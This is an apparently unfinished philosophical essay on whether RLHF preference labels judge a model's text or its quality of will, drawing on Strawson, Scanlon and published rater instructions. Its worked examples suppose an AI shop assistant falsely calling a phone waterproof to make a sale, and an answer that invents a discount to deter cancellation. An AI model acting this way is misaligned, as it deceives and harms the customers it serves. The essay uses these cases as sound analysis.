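# Do RLHF preference labels judge a model's outputs or the quality of its will?

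## How preference labels are made and what philosophers mean by quality of will

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Companies that build chatbots rely on RLHF to make answers more helpful and to discourage false, insulting or dangerous ones.

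Some of the words used to explain these choices, such as "deceptive" and "manipulative", are also used to blame people. Philosophers have argued for decades about what blame responds to. One influential answer is a person's quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that their conduct shows.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to cancel a subscription. One answer lists the steps. Another lists the same steps but opens with a baseless warning that most people who cancel regret it and that a special discount ends tonight. A rater comparing the two marks the second as worse and calls it "manipulative". The rater may mean only that the text would pressure readers. But people who call a salesman manipulative usually mean that he wanted the sale and did not care how he got it. If the rater means the same thing here, the rater has judged the model and used the text as evidence.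 Whether a label judges the text or the model depends on how labels are made and what it takes to judge someone's will.

### From prompt to trained model

Developers start with a model trained on a very large body of writing to produce fluent text, and usually tuned further on examples of good answers. They give it a prompt from a real user or a contractor, and it produces two or more completions. The model generates each piece of text partly at random, so its completions for the same prompt can differ. Developers can also collect completions from different versions of a model.

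A rater then reads the prompt and the completions and picks the better one. That choice is the preference label. At its simplest, it consists of the prompt, two completions and a mark showing which one the rater picked. Some developers also ask raters how strong their preference is, have them score qualities such as accuracy separately, or let them give a written reason.

A model gives too many answers during training for people to compare them all, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the completions raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.

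In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers many prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy trained on the score alone can end up producing strange text that the reward model overrates. One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the labels.

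Raters see the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, the completions and the developer's guidelines. They usually do not see which model wrote which completion, what else it might have answered, or what happened to a real user who followed the advice. They do not see the computation that produced the text. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, which raters may or may not see. Someone who suspects a salesman of manipulation can watch his face, ask his other customers or ask him what he meant, while a rater can only read the text.

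The rater can also be a language model. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described a method called "constitutional AI", in which a language model receives a prompt, two completions and a principle in plain English, and picks the completion that fits the principle better. In that early version, people still labeled for helpfulness, while the AI grader labeled for harmlessness. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that it uses Claude, working from that document, to produce training data that includes rankings of possible responses. OpenAI has also trained models using a grader model with access to OpenAI's written safety policies. AI graders now supply many of developers' preference labels, though developers seldom publish what share.

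A person who calls the subscription answer manipulative might feel some annoyance on the user's behalf. An AI grader probably feels none, but its verdict enters training in the same way. So if a label judges the will behind an answer, it must be possible to make that judgment without feeling anything.

### Strawson on resentment

Discussions of quality of will usually start from *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture that the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson gave to the British Academy. Its stated subject was determinism, roughly the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Some philosophers thought that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. Others thought this defence left out something vital, and looked for it in a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. Strawson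 agreed that something was missing, but he thought it lay in the ordinary feelings that people have about how others treat them.

In Strawson's best-known example, someone steps on my hand, either by accident while trying to help me or "in contemptuous disregard of my existence". The pain may be just as bad either way, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I will not resent the accident. Gratitude works the same way. I have reason to be grateful if you benefit me because you wish me well, but much less reason if the benefit was a side effect of some other plan and you would rather have avoided it. Strawson added that in some conduct, such as a deliberate insult, nearly all of the injury lies in the attitude itself, which is relevant when the conduct consists entirely of words.

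Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes, and described them as "essentially reactions to the quality of others' wills towards us". They rest on a demand that other people show us a reasonable degree of goodwill, or at least no malice or indifferent disregard. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties, and feel indignation rather than resentment when someone flouts it. We also make it of ourselves, and feel guilt when we fall short. A rater normally judges how a model treats someone else, so the reaction to look for is closer to indignation than to resentment.

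Several things can stop us from feeling resentment, or make us think we should not feel it. Later writers, following the philosopher Gary Watson, divide them into excuses and exemptions. Excuses include "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". If a manager lies to a salesman that a discount ends tonight, and the salesman repeats this to customers, he has an excuse. The customers lost out, but he showed them no ill will. We still demand goodwill from someone who has an excuse, and in this case the salesman met that demand.

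Exemptions concern the agent more than the act. Strawson dealt briefly with people who are not themselves, for instance under great strain or post-hypnotic suggestion, and spent longer on young children and people with severe mental disorders. In these cases we drop or greatly reduce the ordinary demand and tend to take what he called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that you can fight with or talk to a person you see this way, but you cannot quarrel or reason with them.

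Developers use preference labels to train models, but that doesn't show that labeling belongs entirely to the objective attitude or that no label could be about a model's will. Strawson held that the objective and participant attitudes are opposed but can coexist to some degree. We can look objectively at a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or for reasons of policy. Parents have to combine the two attitudes all the time, because a small child is not yet a full member of the moral community but is becoming one. A parent who scolds a child for spite hopes to change what the child does next, and may still sincerely condemn the spite.

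On an older view of blame, the difference between judging outputs and judging quality of will would hardly matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces this view to Moritz Schlick, who held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward should be applied in order to work. J. J. C. Smart gave a similar account in 1961, on which blaming someone means assessing their behaviour negatively and believing they would have refrained if given a motive to. A preference label comes close to blame in this sense because it is a negative assessment of an answer, made to change future answers, although adjusting a model's parameters is not obviously the same as giving it a motive. R. Jay Wallace objects that such accounts leave out the backward-looking attitudes that blame involves toward the particular person who did wrong. On these accounts,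 it may also be right to blame someone known to be innocent if the results are good enough. Most recent work on responsibility follows Strawson far enough to share Wallace's worry, and whether labels judge outputs or quality of will matters only to people who share it.

### Strawson's later view

The reactive attitudes have a smaller role in Strawson's later writing. In *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, De Mesel (2022) went through the little-read replies that Strawson wrote to his critics up to 1998. The most striking is his 1995 answer to Rajendra Prasad. Strawson had argued in the lecture that determinism does not imply that everyone always has an excuse or an exemption, and so gives no reason to give up resentment. Prasad pointed out that determinism might make resentment inappropriate without any of the familiar excuses or exemptions.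 Strawson accepted that his argument either failed or assumed what it set out to prove.

He then listed the conditions of acting freely and responsibly, as Prasad had asked, and did not include resentment among them. The agent must not be under overwhelming compulsion and must have had the means and opportunity to act otherwise. Ideally, the agent also knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences.

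According to De Mesel, this makes the reactive attitudes less central in only one respect. They are no longer part of Strawson's account of the conditions of responsibility, but they remain essential to his explanation of why human beings have the concept at all. We have it because we care about the will with which people treat us, and the reactive attitudes express that concern. *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and ‘The Problem of Blame’* (2021) also argues that many philosophers distort what Strawson wrote when they credit him with a "response-dependent" theory, on which, roughly, people are responsible because it is fitting to react to them with resentment or gratitude.

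Prasad's objection is also useful outside the debate on determinism. Strawson drew up his excuses and exemptions with human beings in mind, so they may not cover every reason for withholding resentment. Resentment towards a machine could be inappropriate for a reason he did not list, for instance because the machine has no attitudes towards anyone.

De Mesel also reads Strawson as holding that an agent can show good or ill will only by acting responsibly, so quality of will depends on knowledge and choice. Other philosophers, among them Michael McKenna and David Shoemaker, instead treat quality of will as one of the conditions of responsibility, or at least a candidate for one. If De Mesel is right about Strawson, a rater whose one-word comment really ascribes ill will to the model behind the subscription answer also takes the model to have known what it was doing and to have chosen it.

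### What the will consists of

Strawson used "will" fairly loosely, moving in the lecture between goodwill, regard, attitudes and intentions without carefully distinguishing them. Later philosophers have tried to be more exact. Shoemaker (2014), in *Qualities of Will*, sorts their proposals into three groups, according to whether they take praise and blame to respond to a person's character, their judgment or their regard for others.

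*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) describes a case that helps show how the proposals differ. Travis is a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he comes upon a man lying in the road. He cannot drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Travis's indifference to the man is enough to make him blameworthy, even though he bears him no malice.

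If the will is a matter of character, what Travis did counts against him because it shows that he is ruthless. On T. M. Scanlon's account, the will is a matter of judgment, and a person's attitude towards others consists in the reasons they acted on and the considerations they did not treat as reasons. Travis treated the fare as a reason but not the man's life. McKenna focuses on regard, the worth of the concern an agent has for other people, and Travis had no concern for the man in the road.

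Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder explain quality of will through desires, and it is their account that Altehenger and colleagues build on. What Travis lacks, on this view, is a desire for the things that morality requires him to want. It asks rather little of an agent in the way of reflection. In her earlier work Arpaly held that what matters is a person's concern for moral considerations, whether or not the person thinks of them as moral. (Shoemaker counts that earlier view among the regard theories, so the groups are not watertight.)

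In a healthy adult, faults of character, judgment, regard and desire usually occur together, so it seldom matters which account one prefers. But they can also occur separately. Shoemaker considers people with psychopathy, clinical depression or Alzheimer's dementia, towards whom most of us have mixed feelings. A psychopath, for example, may take a keen interest in what hurts me, but only so that he can hurt me. Shoemaker argues that no single account of the will explains all of our reactions to such people. He concludes that there are several kinds of responsibility, each tied to a different quality of will, so someone can be responsible in one way but not in another.

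A language model is, if anything, a stranger case than these, and what a rater must assume in ascribing a bad will to it depends on the account. On a desire-based account, the rater must assume that the model wants something, or fails to want something it should. On a judgment-based account, the rater must assume that it treats some considerations as reasons and disregards others. This report discusses later whether any model does either, but a rater who means "manipulative" as an accusation is right only if the model does at least one.

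Most preference labels are easy to classify as judgments of the output. The hard cases are those where the rater's complaint sounds like a complaint about a person. In *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility*, Kubala (2025) points out that whether a pianist plays all the right notes of a Chopin étude does not in itself reveal anything about the pianist's attitudes, though playing it lazily might. Reactive attitudes, as Kubala understands them, evaluate a person on the basis of that person's attitudes, so wrong notes alone are not their proper target, even though we criticise pianists for them. When a rater prefers an answer because the other one gets a date wrong or runs too long, the complaint is like criticising a pianist for wrong notes.

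### Attributability and accountability

Blame also comes in more than one form. Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility in a 1996 paper, and Levy summarises the difference in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An action is attributable to a person, in Watson's sense, if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if it is fair to impose sanctions on her for it.

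Altehenger and colleagues explain attributability with a variant of Strawson's example of someone treading on your hand. Abegail steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, while Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. It is fitting to think Babila cruel and disapprove of what she did, but you learn nothing morally relevant about Abegail from her step. They call this combination of negative moral assessment and disapproval "attributability blame", and they stress that it requires no anger, resentment or indignation. Two people who read about a coming strike can blame it on the drivers' greed or the management's stinginess without being upset. One can also consistently think Babila cruel and deny that she deserves punishment, perhaps because one doubts that anyone ever does.

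Not everyone accepts the division. Shoemaker adds a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which he ties to the quality of a person's judgment. Smith (2012) replies to him in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defending a unified account. It seems hard to deny that people can blame calmly, and this matters more for preference labels than the dispute does.

Raters make many comparisons and probably feel indignant at only a few of the answers, but their calm is weak evidence that they judge only texts. A rater can calmly think that whatever wrote the subscription answer has no scruples, and this would already be attributability blame. Hardly any rater is likely to ask whether sanctioning the model would be fair, so if preference labels contain blame at all, attributability is the more likely form.

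Philosophers who write on attributability generally assume that an agent can be responsible even in this sense only if it has a quality of will. Babila's step shows cruelty because she wanted to hurt you. If no comparable attitude lay behind the model's false claim about the discount, a rater who calls the model unscrupulous is mistaken about the model, even if they were right to prefer the other answer.

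## What a verdict on an answer can be about

Ranking two answers and explaining the ranking are separate judgments. It helps to distinguish what the rater sees, what standard the rater applies, what the verdict is about, and what training then changes.

A driving test shows that a verdict can be about more than what the judge observed. The examiner sees about forty minutes of driving and applies an official list of faults, but her verdict is about whether the candidate can drive safely, including at night and in towns where she has never seen him drive. If he passes, he may drive alone.

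Raters who provide preference labels usually see only text, but their verdicts may still be about something else, just as someone who reads a letter may conclude that its writer is heartbroken. Training on those labels changes the model's parameters, and with them its answers to many other prompts, but this doesn't show that the raters were judging the model. A complaint about a burnt cake can likewise lead a cook to turn down the oven.

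The standard also doesn't settle what a verdict is about. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* that "good" and "bad" are always attributive adjectives, meaning they work like "big" in "big flea". A big flea is big for a flea, but it isn't a big animal. If Geach is right, "better" also needs a noun. A completion may be better as a piece of prose, as an answer to the question, or as something to tell this particular customer. Two raters who agree about every detail of the completions may rank them differently because they have different nouns in mind.

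Suppose a customer on a shop's website asks its AI assistant whether a certain phone can go in the pool. The assistant replies, "Yes, it's fully waterproof, and it's our best seller this summer." In fact the phone only resists splashes. A rater who has the correct product sheet marks this reply as worse than one that gives the true rating. The complaint could be about any of these:

- the text, which makes a false claim;
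- the act of giving that text to a customer who is about to go swimming;
- the attitude behind the act, such as indifference to what happens to the customer's phone;
- the standing character of the agent, such as a general readiness to say whatever sells.

The text differs from the act because someone can use the same words for different acts. If someone had asked for an example of a misleading advertisement, the same reply would have been good. The attitude differs from the character because an honest person can tell a lie.

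### Grading by criteria

Judging a text is often like grading fruit. In "On Grading" (1950), the philosopher J. O. Urmson compared calling something good with sorting apples. An apple must have a certain size, ripeness and colour to be labelled "super". *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, a critical chapter on the moral philosophy of the period, explains that in Urmson's view "good" has the same sense whether we apply it to an apple, a gun, a cricketer or a man, and only the criteria differ.

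A rater who checks completions for accuracy and length grades them much as a sorter grades apples. Two apples of the same size, ripeness and colour get the same grade, even if one grower took great care and the other took none.

A rater who works from a list of criteria could still be judging the writer rather than the text. On Urmson's view, we grade people by criteria too. If you doubt that Jones is a good man, I can point out that he pays his debts and is kind to his children, and once you accept this you will presumably grade him as I do. Kindness, one of the criteria here, is an attitude. A developer's checklist could likewise include both "accurate", which is about the text, and "sincere", which on one natural understanding is about whoever wrote it.

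People can also disagree about the criteria, as a communist and a democrat might when discussing Jones. Urmson thought nothing could ultimately settle disputes between moral codes, though he expected hardly anyone to deny that a code is better if it promotes health, wealth and happiness. Two raters could disagree in this way about an accurate but pushy reply if only one of them counts pushiness as a fault.

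Urmson held that calling something "good" is an act of choice that commits us to similar choices in similar situations. This fits preference labels fairly well, since a rater does choose. But *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* objects that an act cannot be true or false, so no evidence could count for or against it, even though Urmson wanted us to be able to give reasons for our grades. The objection seems fair. A rater who discovers that the phone really is waterproof will want to change the label because the original verdict rested on a mistake, so the choice must record some kind of judgment.

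The idea of a commitment to similar choices is still useful, because we can ask which situations count as similar. A rater who marks down the phone reply should also mark it down when another model gives it to another customer with the same phone. If a model gives the same reply for different reasons, whether the rater should still mark it down depends on what the rater was judging.

### The act and the reasons for it

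In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that morality demands it. Gibbard uses the case to introduce Scanlon's distinction, from *Moral Dimensions* (2008), between an act's permissibility and its meaning. An act's meaning is roughly the significance, for the agent and for other people, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reason they did.

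Lillehammer explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) that the distinction rests on two questions. The deliberative question is whether someone may do a certain thing. The critical question is whether, in deciding to do it, they took the right considerations into account in the right way. If I break a promise to you for selfish reasons, my selfishness counts against me, but the act is normally wrong because I promised. A permissible act can also have a bad meaning. A Mafioso who pays for his dinner one night just to show off, without considering the restaurant owner's interests or entitlements, pays what he owes but shows the owner no respect.

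Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, draws a similar contrast in terms of time. We can use a moral principle beforehand to guide what we do, or afterwards to appraise how an agent governed themselves. Preference labels are hard to place in this contrast because the rater looks back at a finished answer, while the developer wants to use the label to shape later ones.

Scanlon holds that blame is a response to the meaning of an action. Judging someone blameworthy means judging that the reasons they acted on reveal attitudes that impair their relations with others. Blaming them also involves changing one's own attitudes accordingly, for instance by treating a former friend as no more than a useful contact. Neither step requires anger or punishment. A rater could take the first step without the second by deciding that the assistant put making a sale ahead of the customer's interests, then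 moving on to the next pair. Scanlon would not call this blame, but it would still be a judgment about the will behind the reply.

Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes affect what is permissible, so the line between permissibility and meaning is less clear than these examples suggest. Intentions can help predict what will happen next. If I break the promise to harm you, I may go on to harm you in other ways. Intentions can also matter when people rely on them, as when a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health to benefit from the will. Scanlon thinks intention matters in that case only because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people or exploit their mistakes.

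Lillehammer thinks this concedes too little. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and were thrown out in the preliminary round. What I say is true and they would have found out eventually, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that my purpose is part of what makes this the kind of act it is, and that anyone who recognises it as deliberate humiliation needs no deeper explanation of why it is wrong. Scanlon resists such a view because he holds that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer answers that the same argument would cast doubt on whether we can choose our means, since we also choose those by judging what we have reason to do. He adds that Scanlon has no obvious need for the restriction, having already separated impermissibility from blame.

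The example of humiliation is persuasive, and it matters for the words raters use. Some words for acts include an intention in their meaning, so a rater who applies such a word in its full sense to what a model did also ascribes that intention. "Humiliate", in Lillehammer's deliberate sense, is one of these words. Philosophers disagree about whether "deceive" is another.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that actions are soon over, and that we can hold an action against someone only if it came from something durable in their character. On his view, praise and blame treat the act as a sign of that character, not just of a particular intention. Hume thought this explained why we blame people less for hasty acts than for acts they have thought over, and why we do not blame them for the bad results of what they do in ignorance.

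On Scanlon's account, blame goes further than a negative evaluation of someone's character because it includes a change in how one relates to them. A judgment of someone's will may not always be a judgment of their character, however. Kubala makes a similar point about artists, whose commitment to a view of what is aesthetically valuable may last only as long as their work on a single piece. If that is right, a person can show real contempt on one occasion without being a contemptuous person. A rater would also need more evidence to judge character than to judge will. One reply about a phone might reveal an attitude, but it would be poor evidence of a settled readiness to mislead customers.

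### Three readings of one word

Even when a rater writes a comment, it may be unclear which of these things the comment is about. Suppose the rater calls the phone reply "deceptive". On the effect reading, this means that the text tends to leave readers with a false belief, whatever the assistant wanted. People call a calm sea deceptive in this sense without thinking that it is trying to fool them.

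On the appearance reading, the rater means that the text seems to express an intention to deceive. To someone who knows the phone's true rating, the mention of a best seller may make the reply sound like a dishonest sales pitch. The rater can be right about how the text sounds even if there is no intention to deceive behind it, just as a novelist can write a dishonest sales pitch for a character without trying to deceive anyone.

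On the attitude reading, the rater means that whoever or whatever produced the reply intended to create a false belief or had no concern for the truth. If there was no such attitude, the comment is false, however bad the reply was.

An answer's effect can differ from its appearance. An outrageous sales pitch may seem dishonest but fool nobody, and a flat statement from an outdated manual may fool everyone even though it seems sincere. Appearance is easier to confuse with attitude, because we normally take how people's words sound as evidence of what they intend. According to Kubala, reactive attitudes can arise only when there appears to be a will, and an excuse can cancel that appearance and with it the reason for resentment. But a rater who calls an answer "deceptive" to mean that it sounds deceptive need not withdraw the label on learning that nobody meant to deceive, because the text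 still sounds the same.

### Keeping the text fixed

One way to tell whether a verdict is about the will is to ask whether it ought to change if the model produced the same text for different reasons.

Kubala's discussion of Jackson Pollock comes close to applying the test to a painting. Suppose we admire Pollock for a canvas and then discover that a randomized paint machine produced it. We stop admiring Pollock for it, although the canvas looks exactly as it did. The discovery would not affect a judgment that the canvas has too much yellow in one corner.

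The test is whether the verdict ought to change, rather than whether it would, because raters are not perfectly consistent. Someone who feels sorry for the assistant might forgive a factual error, and someone who dislikes chatbots might keep calling the reply dishonest after learning that it was an innocent mistake. Neither reaction would show what "inaccurate" or "dishonest" means. Raters seldom know the reasons behind a completion, but the test still applies because it concerns what they should conclude if they did.

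Scanlon's point about prediction needs care, because an assistant's reasons can change a verdict simply by changing what we should expect from it. An assistant that misleads customers to increase sales will probably mislead them about other products too, so a developer may judge it less reliable than one that gets a single fact wrong, without blaming either. To test whether a verdict is about the will, we should therefore also hold the expected consequences fixed, including the assistant's likely behaviour with other customers.

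### The waterproof phone

The assistant could have arrived at its reply about the phone in several ways. It may have relied on outdated data: the previous version was waterproof, the manufacturer has since left out a seal, and the assistant had no sign of the change. It may have had no information about water resistance and guessed, although it could easily have consulted the product sheet. It may have had the correct sheet and called the phone waterproof because it wanted the sale. (Whether a language model can want anything is a separate question, but this example assumes that this one can.) Or the shop may have put a false line about the phone in the part of the assistant's prompt that customers do not see, and the assistant may have trusted it.

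The customer, the question and every word of the reply stay the same. The table gives the verdicts a fully informed rater could defend.

| Verdict on the reply | Outdated data | Careless guess | Wish to sell | False line in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worse than the accurate reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive, on the effect reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
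| Sounds like a dishonest sales pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant was careless | No | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant was dishonest | No | Arguable | Yes | No |

The reply is equally false in every case, and a customer who believes it is equally likely to ruin the phone. It also sounds equally honest or dishonest whether the assistant wants the sale or has merely trusted an old data sheet. So the verdicts on its effect and appearance are the same in every case.

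The verdicts on the assistant do change. If its data was outdated, the assistant has the excuse of ignorance that Strawson described, and calling it dishonest would be unfair. The guess is harder to classify. The assistant answered so confidently that it implied it knew, and it may not have cared whether its answer was true. That would show a lack of regard for the customer, though a milder one than lying to make a sale. But someone who cares a good deal about the customer can also guess in a momentary lapse, so the guess alone does not show what the assistant's attitude was.

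When the false line comes from the shop, the assistant is like a salesman whose manager has given him false information. The accusation of dishonesty may still be correct, but against someone else. If the shop's owner wrote the line to sell more phones, the owner deceived the customer through the assistant. If the owner copied the wrong row from a spreadsheet, the owner was probably careless, but nobody was dishonest.

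The table omits "The assistant shouldn't have said that" because philosophers disagree about how such judgments work. *Intention and permissibility* (Saemi, 2009) contrasts two kinds of view. Objectivists hold that an act is permissible if a reason really justifies it, while subjectivists hold that it is permissible if the agent believes it necessary for a moral purpose. Since nothing justified telling this customer that the phone was waterproof, an objectivist can give the same verdict in every case. A subjectivist could say that the assistant acted permissibly when it relied on the old data or the false line, if it believed it was telling the customer the truth and counted that as a moral purpose. Saemi places the truth somewhere between the two views. Whether a verdict on the act changes with the assistant's reasons therefore depends on which view of permissibility is correct.

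The rater should prefer the reply that gives the phone's true rating, whatever the assistant's reasons were, so the preference label stays the same. Those reasons affect only the rater's explanation, and only if the explanation is about the assistant.

The same label could still have different results in training. If the assistant had guessed, rewarding the accurate reply might teach it to check the product sheet. If it had trusted a false line in its prompt, the same reward might teach it to doubt what shops tell it about their products, which would do harm when the shops are right. A developer therefore has a practical reason to find out why a model gave a bad answer, even if the developer doesn't care whether anyone is to blame.

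### Judging the work and judging the maker

Someone might object that a completion is an artifact, and that judging an artifact is never judging its maker. The best-known argument for separating them comes from literary criticism. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley claimed that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. In their view, a poem has to work, as a pudding or a machine does, and critics find out whether it works by examining the poem. Readers should attribute any attitudes it expresses to the poem's speaker. Attributing them to the poet takes a further inference about the poet's life.

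This is a good defence of the appearance reading. A rater can find contempt in a completion's voice, as a critic can in a poem's, without deciding whether anyone feels it. But Wimsatt and Beardsley were arguing about the standard for a successful poem. They did not deny that we can judge poets, and they allowed inquiries into what poets thought and felt, as long as critics did not mistake these for criticism of the poem.

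They also distinguish poetry from practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly infer what the sender meant. The reply about the phone is much closer to a practical message than to a poem. But working out what a message means is different from judging the sender's will. The customer can understand the assistant fully without knowing whether it cares about the phone.

Kubala agrees that we often appraise works of art without thinking about the people who made them, but he argues that we also respond to artists for the attitudes they show in their works. Leni Riefenstahl's film *Triumph of the Will* (1935) invites awe and admiration for Hitler at the Nuremberg rallies, and viewers who condemn her for this are responding to an attitude she endorsed in making it. This refutes the claim that judging an artifact never involves judging its maker. The claim does hold for complaints about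 skill alone, such as those about a pianist's wrong notes.

A rater can praise or blame the source of a completion without knowing which model wrote it. People who find litter at a campsite can think that whoever left it should be ashamed, and Kubala holds that we can likewise feel grateful to the unknown maker of a masterpiece. A rater could condemn whatever produced the phone reply in the same way, but if no attitude lay behind the reply, this would be as misplaced as admiring Pollock for a machine's painting.

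It can also be unclear who the maker is. Pollock did not control every curve of paint on his canvases, but Kubala points out that he chose which ones to exhibit and so took responsibility even for features he had not planned. A choreographer may have an excuse when a dancer trips, but a film director may have none when the cinematographer lights every scene too garishly. Kubala is writing about art, but similar reasoning could apply to a shop that puts an assistant on its website. The shop did not write the reply about the phone, but it chose to let the assistant answer customers and may have known how often it got such things wrong. A customer with a ruined phone could then have good reason to resent the shop, even if the assistant has no attitudes.

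## What rater instructions tell raters to judge

Developers could settle some of these questions by telling raters whether to judge the model's intentions or only a text's effect on readers. Several companies have published instructions they gave to raters, and journalists have obtained others.

Rater instructions are limited evidence of what raters judge, because raters do not always follow them and companies publish few. The most complete published instructions date from 2020 to 2023, and companies have replaced the models they trained with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents about how their models should behave, but neither company wrote them mainly for raters.

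### Early instructions at OpenAI

In 2020 OpenAI paid raters to compare short summaries of posts on the discussion website Reddit. It told them that a good summary is a shorter text that "tries to accomplish the same purpose" as the original post. A summary cannot try to do anything, but people often talk about texts as if they could, and OpenAI presumably did the same here. A verb like "tries" in an instruction is therefore weak evidence that raters had to judge anyone's will.

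OpenAI had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This came close to measuring the summary's effect, because it recorded what a reader would believe from the summary alone. If a rater concluded that a woman had left her boyfriend, and then learned from the post that he had left her, the summary had misled at least one reader. The rater could report this without considering whether the model had meant to mislead.

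Two years later OpenAI used preference labels to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that answered requests of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an excerpt from the instructions OpenAI gave its raters, about 40 contractors. The raters' job was to "evaluate these outputs" and make sure the outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless.

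OpenAI defined these words mostly in terms of the text and its effects. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task, so the only intention raters had to work out was the user's. A truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should not say that the reason isn't totally clear, because she never went to jail and the user needs to know that. Such an answer makes no outright false claim, but it would leave the user believing she went to jail, so it is misleading if judged by its effect.

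OpenAI defined harmlessness as not causing harm to people, property, the environment or important institutions. Yet its first example, "treating other humans with kindness, respect and consideration", sounds more like a description of someone's attitude. The word "other" also suggests that whoever produced the output is human. OpenAI may have had human writers in mind, since the contractors who rated outputs also wrote sample answers for the model to learn from. Raters who applied the phrase to a model's output could only look at how the text treated the people it addressed or mentioned.

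The instructions told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This is the excerpt's most direct mention of a will. But raters have to imagine the same good will behind both outputs, so it can't make one better than the other. Suppose two replies correctly say whether a phone is waterproof, but in one the answer comes after three paragraphs about seals. A rater would prefer the shorter reply without having to think any worse of whoever sent the longer one.

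The subscription answer fits this less neatly, because someone trying to help you cancel would be unlikely to invent a discount that ends tonight. A rater might reject the answer because it doesn't sound like such a person. The rater would then be judging how the answer appears, still without accusing the model of anything.

Raters may not have seen this principle when they made the labels that trained InstructGPT. The excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness in most tasks. When raters labeled the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, and it kept revising the instructions during the project. Raters could therefore have preferred a useful answer with a false detail in training but ranked it lower in the final evaluations. Neither order of priorities, however, requires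 raters to consider why the model wrote what it did.

Ouyang and colleagues considered measuring something closer to an attitude. They wanted InstructGPT to be honest, and they noted that measuring honesty requires comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer. They saw no way to find out what a model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true, and admitted that this captured only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness. By this measure, the assistant that makes a false claim because its product sheet is outdated scores as badly as the one that makes it to get the sale. OpenAI left this difference out because it could not detect it, so the omission does not show that nobody there cared about it.

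Early in the project, raters marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but this took too much guesswork about how people would use them, so OpenAI switched to narrower questions. Raters ticked boxes for outputs that contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. In a separate task, they scored how toxic an output was, both overall and relative to what they would expect after the preceding text. A rude continuation of a rude passage could get a neutral score on the second scale. We make a similar allowance for people who lose their temper when provoked, but these raters were comparing a text with their expectations and did not have to judge anyone's temper.

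All nineteen raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. This is easy to believe, because a rater could do the job without deciding whether InstructGPT meant anything by its answers.

### "Lying isn't helpful"

Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. In 2022 it had them chat with a model that offered two answers at each turn and choose the more helpful and honest one. In another task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Choosing an answer in that task counted against it, so the meaning of a choice depends on the question the rater was asked. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so one rater might have thought of harm as damage and another as malice, with both following the instructions.

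Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful". In ordinary English, someone who gives you wrong directions by mistake has not lied, so raters who took the word literally had to judge what the model believed. But Anthropic did not expect raters to check many facts, and it found that they often preferred answers with links that led nowhere. It described such links as one of the simplest kinds of "lies" to expose. It presumably added the quotation marks, which were absent from the raters' instructions, because a dead link misleads people whether or not the model knows it is dead.

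In the later stages of the project, Anthropic also let some raters rewrite an answer, and it recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. Each of these pairs matched a text that was partly a person's work with one that was entirely a model's, and they made up less than a tenth of the data from those stages. It is far more natural to say that the rater had improved the text than that the label ranked the rater's own will above the model's, as it would if preference labels compared the wills behind two answers.

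### Breaking a rule without meaning to

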